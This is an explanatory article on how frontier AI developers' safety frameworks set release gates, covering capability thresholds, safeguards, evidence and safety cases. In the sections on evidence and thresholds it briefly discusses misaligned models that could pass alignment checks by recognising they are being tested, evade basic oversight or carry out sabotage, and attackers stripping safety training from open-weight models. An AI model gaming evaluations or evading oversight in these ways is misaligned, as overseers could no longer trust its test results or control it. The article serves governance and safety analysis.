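# Release gates in frontier AI safety frameworks: how requirements are tied to owners, evidence and checks

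## What a release gate is and where developers place them

Suppose an AI company has just trained a new general-purpose model that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company's testers have spent weeks checking whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a defended network, and its engineers have built filters to block such requests. Someone now has to decide whether to release the model to the public. If the testers found a dangerous ability and the filters are easy to bypass, the release should wait.

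A release gate is a decision point that a model may not pass until someone has shown that stated requirements hold. Developers set out their gates in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies by which they manage the most severe risks of their most capable ("frontier") models. Few of these frameworks use the word "gate". Meta, for example, writes of a "decision on deployment", which serves as a gate. The phrase "release gate" can also have a different meaning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses "release gate regulation" for a regime in which a government regulator authorises deployment, whereas developers write and operate the gates in safety frameworks themselves.

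A gate has six parts:

1. The step it blocks, such as the start of a training run, use by the developer's own staff, or public release.
2. The trigger, the event that makes the gate apply: a plan to launch, say, or a test score above a set level.
3. The requirements, which are statements of what must be true before the step. Many call for safeguards, measures that lower risk, such as misuse filters, limits on access or protection of the model's files against theft.
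4. The evidence, which comes as separate items (a test result, a log, a system setting, a signed review). Each item has an acceptance criterion, a result fixed in advance that the item must show before the requirement counts as met.
5. The person who decides.
6. What follows a refusal: more tests, stronger safeguards, a narrower release or none.

The owner is responsible for a requirement and its evidence, and the verifier checks what the owner submits. The verifier can test the model or a safeguard by running it and measuring what it does, or inspect records, settings or facilities directly. The verifier can also conduct an audit, a systematic review of whether people followed the rules or whether the evidence supports their claims. Some developers also build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

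A release gate is different from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that brings further requirements into force once a model reaches it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as an "if-then commitment": if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will add stronger security and real-time monitoring. The threshold is the "if", and a model can cross it in the middle of training without work having to stop. Work stops at the gate, where somebody has to show that the developer has carried out the "then".

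Monitoring, the continuous watching of a model in use, lets a company notice misuse and close an account only after the misuse has begun. It is therefore not a release gate, though a gate may require working monitoring before launch. A launch checklist is closer to a gate, since it can have requirements, evidence and signatures. It is a gate only if someone has the power to refuse the launch when an item is incomplete, even if the team promises to fix the problem the following week.

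### Where the idea comes from

Manufacturers had gates long before AI companies did. The management scholar Robert Cooper coined the term "Stage-Gate" for a way of developing new products in which stages of work alternate with decisions about whether to continue. *The Stage-Gate Model* dates the term's first appearance in print to 1988. Each of Cooper's gates has deliverables that the project team must bring, criteria for judging them, and an output, typically Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. The gatekeepers are senior managers who control the money and staff for the next stage. Cooper compares the process to stud poker, in which bets grow as players see more cards.

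The comparison fits AI only in part. Cooper's gatekeepers ask whether a product is ready and whether it will be profitable, and they can stop a project simply by not funding it. By the time an AI model reaches its release gate, the developer has already paid for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Refusing release holds back the income that was meant to cover that cost.

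NASA uses a stricter version of the gate. Its projects move from one phase to the next through Key Decision Points, each preceded by one or more life-cycle reviews, many of which an independent Standing Review Board conducts. A review has entrance criteria, which set out what the project must have ready beforehand, and success criteria, which set out what it must show to pass. These criteria are in *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering rules, which also require engineers to word each requirement so that it can be verified individually. The board's chair and the project manager then brief the management councils, and one designated official, the Decision Authority, decides whether the project proceeds. NASA separates these roles more firmly than Cooper's scheme does, because the board that judges the evidence neither runs the project nor makes the decision.

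In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a published AI policy with conditions for going ahead, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That promise has the main parts of a gate: a blocked step, a requirement and a refusal. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

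The share of frameworks that commit to restricting development or deployment has fallen somewhat as more companies have published them. When only a handful of firms had frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, reported in its *Issue Brief* that every one included such a commitment. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, and METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Some of those frameworks, including Meta's, have since changed.

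### How Meta's gate works

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the first version, from February 2025. It covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta calls the three stages of its process "anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate", and "decide".

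At the anticipate stage, Meta staff record the capabilities they expect the model to have and how they plan to deploy it, and they choose comparable models to measure it against. Experts also identify "threat scenarios", the ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. In the next stage, testers examine the model, usually without safeguards, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level. The model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment setting. Any other model is "moderate or lower".

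The gating process is most specific in Meta's cybersecurity tests. Testers first give the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does no further testing. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the deployment until testers have tried the model on realistic attacks, such as breaking into a network of several defended machines. This step is a smaller gate within the larger release gate, and its conditions are stated in advance.

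Other criteria are looser. For biological risks, Meta gives an illustrative acceptance criterion based on BioTIER, a set of questions, some of which cover information useful to weapon makers. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attempts to trick it. A model could therefore answer unsafely in up to 60 per cent of those attempts and still meet that second threshold. Meta says it may make the criterion stricter for more capable models or riskier deployments.

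At the decide stage, reviewers estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A model initially rated high risk may be released only once Meta has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards, or approve. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, so how far the Director can act alone is not quite clear. In Cooper's terms, approval is Go and a request for more testing or safeguards is Recycle, but no outcome corresponds to Kill. The 2025 version used the label "Stop" for critical-risk models and "Do not release" for high-risk ones; the 2026 version uses "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still commits to holding back a model whose safeguards fall short, but it now describes this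 as a delay while more work is done.

### From the start of training to general release

Developers can place a gate at any point from the start of a training run to the publication of the finished model. Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Early gates matter because some harms can occur without a release. A thief can steal a model during development, and the developer's staff can use it internally. Meta's five kinds of deployment, together with continued development, form a fairly complete list of the places where a gate can go.

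| Step | Who has the model afterwards | What Meta undertakes (version 2, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued development | Meta's developers | For a critical model, to continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
| Internal deployment | Meta personnel only | To assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outside parties | To weigh the remaining risk and decide before deployment |
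| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users | To run a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than its predecessors, and to add safeguards first if the risk proves materially higher |
| Closed release | Users of Meta's products, without the model's weights | To complete the full process and publish a report on the risks, tests and safeguards |
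| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | To do the same, and also to test versions with further training in dangerous skills |

Internal deployment is the weakest example of a gate. Meta counts internal use as a kind of deployment but notes that not every requirement applies to every kind. Its specific commitment for internal use is to assess the risk regularly and, as appropriate, send a summary to the authorities, which is closer to monitoring than to a gate.

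Meta rates a model together with its planned deployment, so the same model can pass one gate and fail the next. For internal use, testers measure the hacking ability of the base model. If outside developers will use the model through an API (an interface through which their software sends requests to a model on the company's servers), testers add the tools those developers would add. If outsiders will be able to train the model further, testers also train it further and check how much more dangerous it becomes.

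### Releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without going through a company. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a developer cannot recall weights once they are released. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas after a weight release, a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

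Once a model's weights are published, an attacker can also remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed discussion of what this means for the release gate. It is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI has a commercial interest in keeping such releases possible, which makes the paper's strict recommendations somewhat more credible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Filters and account checks don't prevent this, because they run on servers that the attacker no longer needs.

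The gate for an open-weight model therefore has to provide all the protection that a hosted model gets from its gate and from later monitoring and correction. Tse and colleagues want developers to set danger thresholds at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They also want testers to attack the model as a well-equipped adversary would, by retraining it or editing its weights, because asking the released version dangerous questions gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do. Developers would then judge the release by the most dangerous version the testers can produce. A high refusal rate, the kind of measure Meta's BioTIER criterion uses, is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe unless the model still refuses after such an attack.

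Keeping hazardous material out of the training data holds up comparatively well as a safeguard, since a user cannot restore knowledge that the model never had. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information. The release gate comes at the very end of development, but a developer may have to start work before training begins in order to pass it.

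Strict gates withhold some of the benefits of open weights, which let researchers examine a model, let hospitals and firms keep their data on their own premises, and give poorer countries a technology they could not afford to build. Some researchers therefore propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. That seems fair for a model well behind the frontier. It is flawed as a general rule because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large one. Others besides the developer also bear the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, since both the files and the risks easily cross borders.

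A release decision can also allow restricted or staged access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release, with each decision tied to "concrete, testable safety criteria", and Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Their example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have withdrawn the model. If new evidence moves a model into the suspension zone after its weights are published, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures in the wider world, such as better defences against the attacks the model makes easier.

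## How requirements are set

Most requirements take an if-then form: if a model can do X (the capability threshold), then Y (the requirement) must hold before Z (the step that the gate blocks). Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, said it chose this form in 2023, when models did little more than chat, because it wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but could arrive quickly. The form lets a developer promise expensive safeguards but pay for them only when a model makes them necessary.

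The strength of the promise depends on how X, Y and Z are worded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worry about much the same dangers, chiefly weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up its own development, but they word the conditional promise quite differently.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three "Tracked Categories" of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent.

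| Category | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, make a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
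| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Do AI research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Which step OpenAI blocks depends on the level and the category. If a model is High in biology, OpenAI will not deploy it externally until its safeguards against misuse meet the High standard. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. For High self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls, such as strict limits on access to the model's weights.

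At the Critical level, OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard, but the framework elsewhere also requires working safeguards during development.

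At either level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI describes a procedure for meeting this standard but doesn't attach a probability to it. Staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough.

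Deciding whether a model meets the condition for a requirement also involves judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above a threshold is only a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The finding depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

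Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a graded set of safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards.

ASL-3 consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard listed seven criteria, including several layers of defence, fast repair of any weakness, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. The security standard listed the thieves that Anthropic had to keep out, such as criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, and those it did not have to, such as state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly 5 to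 10 per cent of its employees for this work. If it could neither meet ASL-3 nor find interim measures that gave the same assurance, it would restrict deployment and further training.

These levels were not completely fixed. Anthropic had already replaced some detailed rules with broader outcomes in 2024, and it never wrote a full specification for ASL-4.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stopped using the levels to set future requirements. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its central table has four thresholds: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the table separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole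 industry.

The two lists are fairly close on known weapons. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters no weaker than its original ones. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

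Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry diverge on novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that can withstand well-funded teams, with security at roughly level 4 on the RAND research institute's scale. The recommended standard therefore rises much faster than the company's own commitment as the capability becomes more dangerous.

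Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics can fairly reply that a standard is not a requirement if nobody has committed to meeting it. The table has the conditional's X and Y but mostly lacks a Z, because it does not link the strong argument to a particular training run or launch. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. That commitment dated from the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

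### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list five months later. Google sorts thresholds by how severe the harm is. A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower threshold for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

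| Level | What the model can do, or has done | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (critical) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Help the same actors enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Cyber uplift (critical) | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
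| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |
| AI research acceleration (critical) | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
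| AI research automation (critical) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

The security level numbers follow RAND's scale, except for Level 2+, which Google added to stop disloyal insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from that level, the plan can be to move the alert threshold. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If a model reaches a critical level, Google adds a safety case to that assessment, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk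 acceptable.

For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google requires that finding only before external deployment. For AI research, it also requires the finding before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating research. Continued development depends only on security, so Google's framework has no counterpart to OpenAI's halt. Even the security levels are recommendations, and Google can accept less if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

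Google gives no figures for severe or significant harm, so an outsider can't tell what separates them. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer considers the tracked levels an improvement but objects that Google still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

All three companies measure how much a model helps against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic's version 2.2 uses the online resources of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline avoids the weakness of using marginal risk as a general rule, which is that the capability threshold rises as rival models improve. But OpenAI and Google do consider what other companies' models already make possible when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards on this ground, it must announce the change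 and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Measures, results and arguments

A developer can set a requirement by naming a measure that must be in place, a result the developer must achieve, or an argument that someone must judge adequate.

Measures are the easiest to check. OpenAI's security controls for High models include multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical systems. An inspector with access could confirm all of these in a few days. But this would show only that the controls exist, and a company can have all of them and still lose its weights to an attack nobody planned for. Lists of measures also go out of date, and Anthropic stopped specifying controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid".

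Precise rules make breaches visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and included the review in its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months and removed the fixed margin. These changes may well have been sensible, as the old deadline was producing rushed tests, but Anthropic could report the lapses only because the rules contained numbers.

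Requiring a result comes closer to what people care about, which is whether the safeguards work, and leaves engineers free to change their methods. Meta's BioTIER criterion is one example. Another is Anthropic's plan to make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The drawback of such requirements is that a weak attack produces a good result, so whoever checks them has to know how hard the testers tried and what resources they had.

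A test result also needs a pass mark. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help "consistently". It declined to say how many hours of attack the system should survive, saying that a principled pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor users and how fast it could respond. That is reasonable, but without a number, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same data amounts to a pass. OpenAI's procedure is better in this respect because staff must choose a score for each safeguard, though the framework does not include the scores.

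Anthropic's "strong argument", Google's safety case and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" are all requirements of the last kind, which a company meets by making an argument. An argument can cover what the other two kinds miss: how safeguards work in combination, what happens if one fails, and whether the developer has overlooked a threat. A company also can't meet the requirement by completing a list of controls that no longer matter. But there is no fact that would settle a dispute over whether the argument is adequate, and at present each company decides whether its own is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

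In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic commits itself mostly to measures and results, which an outsider with access could check. Its standard for actual safety, however, is an argument, which can't be checked in the same way. A developer could combine these by requiring an argument and naming in advance the measures and results that must support it. OpenAI comes closest, with an appendix that lists claims (for example, that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model), safeguards that could support each claim, and tests of those safeguards. But OpenAI calls the list illustrative and warns readers not to treat it as a checklist for any launch.

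### The threshold for automated AI research

So far the trouble has been with the "then". Anthropic's threshold for automated research has an "if" that is extremely hard to judge. The worry is that AI which does AI research could improve so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. In version 3.4, Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if either of two conditions holds:

1. Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive.
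2. AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated research. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, in such a way that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

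Anthropic explains "twice the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use for training, and better algorithms triple what they get out of each unit of it. The "effective scale-up" is then 3 × 3 = 9. This growth compounds, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold scale-up.

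The result depends heavily on the baseline. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3), which put the doubled rate at roughly 1,000-fold. The factor of 3, for improvements made after the main training run, was an informal estimate. Against that older baseline, an 81-fold year would be only about 1.2 times as fast as normal, because 81 is roughly 35 to the power of 1.2. The 9 in the newer policy is only an illustration, so there is no official figure to compare a year's progress with.

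Anthropic has reworded the condition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity does not count, since that need not double the rate of progress. In July it decided that the threshold is also not crossed when AI tools only offset a slowdown, because the slowdown might continue to cancel the gains. For example, progress might have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without the tools but stayed at 9-fold with them. The tools would have doubled the rate, since 9-fold progress equals two successive 3-fold gains, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

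A few people inside Anthropic could probably tell that the model had crossed the threshold, but they would likely date the crossing only afterwards. The substitution condition depends on opinion because Anthropic won't remove its researchers to test whether models can replace them, and the researchers themselves are best placed to judge. The acceleration condition requires a trend, which takes months to appear. The wording "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act earlier on a forecast, but others can dispute a forecast. Outsiders mostly lack the figures on computing power and algorithms that they would need to start an assessment.

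OpenAI and Google have not solved this either. One of OpenAI's Critical conditions is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. This is clearer than Anthropic's doubling but takes longer to confirm, and it is so much higher that a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold without being near OpenAI's. Google's acceleration level doesn't specify a multiple. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The first finding depends on what counts as "significant" and "end-to-end", and another assessor could accept the same facts and place the line elsewhere.

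Once Anthropic's models cross this threshold, the least measurable of those it sets, the company must send any heavily redacted risk report on them to an outside reviewer. Anthropic itself judges whether the models have crossed it, so the review becomes compulsory only when the company concludes that they have.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. In practice this meant applying ASL-3 safeguards and then running further tests to make sure that the model did not need ASL-4. Weak or inconclusive tests therefore led to more protection, even if Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous.

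To show this, Anthropic had to map the likely threats and test the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. It also had to demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from the model, and to forecast how much its scores might rise with better techniques before the next round of testing.

Anthropic soon applied the rule to biology, activating ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are released before such studies end. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Precaution was enough for the company to decide what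 it should do, but being unable to rule out the risk proved a weak argument for persuading other developers or governments to act.

The rule also requires judgment about how much doubt is enough to trigger it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It said in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A strict reader might say that the rule should already have applied. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what the threshold would have required, but did not declare that the model had crossed it.

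Version 3.4 has no general rule of this kind. Anthropic now builds caution into particular thresholds. For example, its threshold for misaligned AI applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could carry out catastrophic sabotage. Google does the same with its stealth level, and its alert thresholds add a margin below each critical level. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding, but it does not promise to treat the threshold as crossed when doubt remains.

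A company can more easily keep to a precautionary approach when the safeguard causes little disruption. Anthropic says that it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and an unnecessary filter mostly inconveniences some biologists. If OpenAI took the same approach when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a Critical threshold, it would have to stop development, possibly for a long time, since no later and stronger model would be any easier to clear. Commercial pressure gives a company a strong incentive to conclude that its model is below such a threshold, and loose wording makes that conclusion easier to reach.

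## How a requirement is tied to evidence

At the gate, a developer has to match each requirement with evidence that it has been met. Engineers do this through traceability, which means numbering every requirement and listing beside it the test, log or inspection that shows it has been met. They also number the evidence, so that anyone reading a test report can find the requirement it relates to.

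Linking requirements to evidence and evidence to requirements exposes different gaps. If the rules call for a filter on every product but the file only has tests of the chat product, a reviewer who starts from the requirements will find no evidence for the other products. A reviewer who starts from the evidence may find a test that serves no requirement. That test may be wasted effort, or it may cover a danger that the people writing the rules forgot.

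Gaps of the first kind can last a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters for eleven months. A row that read "bioweapon filter: in place" would have been true of the public products. A table with one row for each group of users would probably have had an empty cell for contractors.

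Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, describes a method for building software with AI coding agents and a trial of it on twelve small projects. The agents numbered their design commitments and recorded how they had resolved critical faults, but no step compared the finished program with either list. Four broken commitments were found, all by chance. In one case, the design called for processing data as a stream, but the program used more memory as its input grew. Moreira concludes that a commitment is protected only if some test would fail when the program breaks it. The same standard suits release gates, because evidence doesn't support a requirement if it would look the same whether or not the requirement was met.

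### Claims, arguments and evidence

A traceability table links a requirement to its evidence but doesn't show why the evidence is enough. Suppose the requirement is that novices can't use a model to make a pathogen, and the evidence is that the model refused 98 of 100 dangerous questions. To conclude that the requirement is met, a reader has to assume that the questions resemble what a real attacker would ask, that the two questions the model answered were not the important ones, and that no simple trick bypasses the refusals. A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. It starts with a claim, uses an argument to break it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

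*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to the arguments and evidence that support them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its section on misaligned AI makes eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

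Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If a misaligned model has a one-in-five chance of passing each of two checks, and the chances are independent, it passes both one time in 25. But if it passes by recognising that it is being tested, and the same trick works on both checks, the chance of passing both stays close to one in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A table that recorded only that the model passed both checks would not show this problem.

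### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in older industries start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers also tend to argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing badly wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not simply because it didn't crash in testing. An AI developer that followed the older practice would also keep evidence about its choice of training data and methods, which matters even more for gates before training.

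They also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. One published template lists test results under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why those tests would have revealed the ability to carry out such attacks. Every row of a traceability table has this weakness unless someone adds the reasoning.

Another danger is "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly objected that writing safety cases has bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a proper safety case. That is a good answer about how the method should work, but it is less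 reassuring when a company has a launch date and its staff know which conclusion the document has to reach.

The complaint about timing seems right to me only with a qualification about testing.

Aircraft engineers know a great deal about how metal fails, but a model's abilities emerge from training, and developers often discover them only by testing. AI developers will therefore rely on tests more than aircraft engineers do. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on neural networks.

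They also oppose turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a good case depends on context and changes over time. This is hard to reconcile with a gate, which needs acceptance criteria that staff can't adjust after seeing the results. A developer can meet both needs by fixing the criteria for one release and revising the argument before the next.

### OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports

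Version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) divides the evidence between two internal documents. One is the Capabilities Report, in which staff compile the results of automated tests that every covered model undergoes before deployment, with notes on anything that affects their interpretation. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers.

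OpenAI's Safeguards Report matches each route to severe harm in the planned deployment with the safeguards OpenAI plans to use against it. It also includes evidence of how well the safeguards work, an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. This is close to a traceability table, and the scores that staff set for each safeguard serve as its acceptance criteria.

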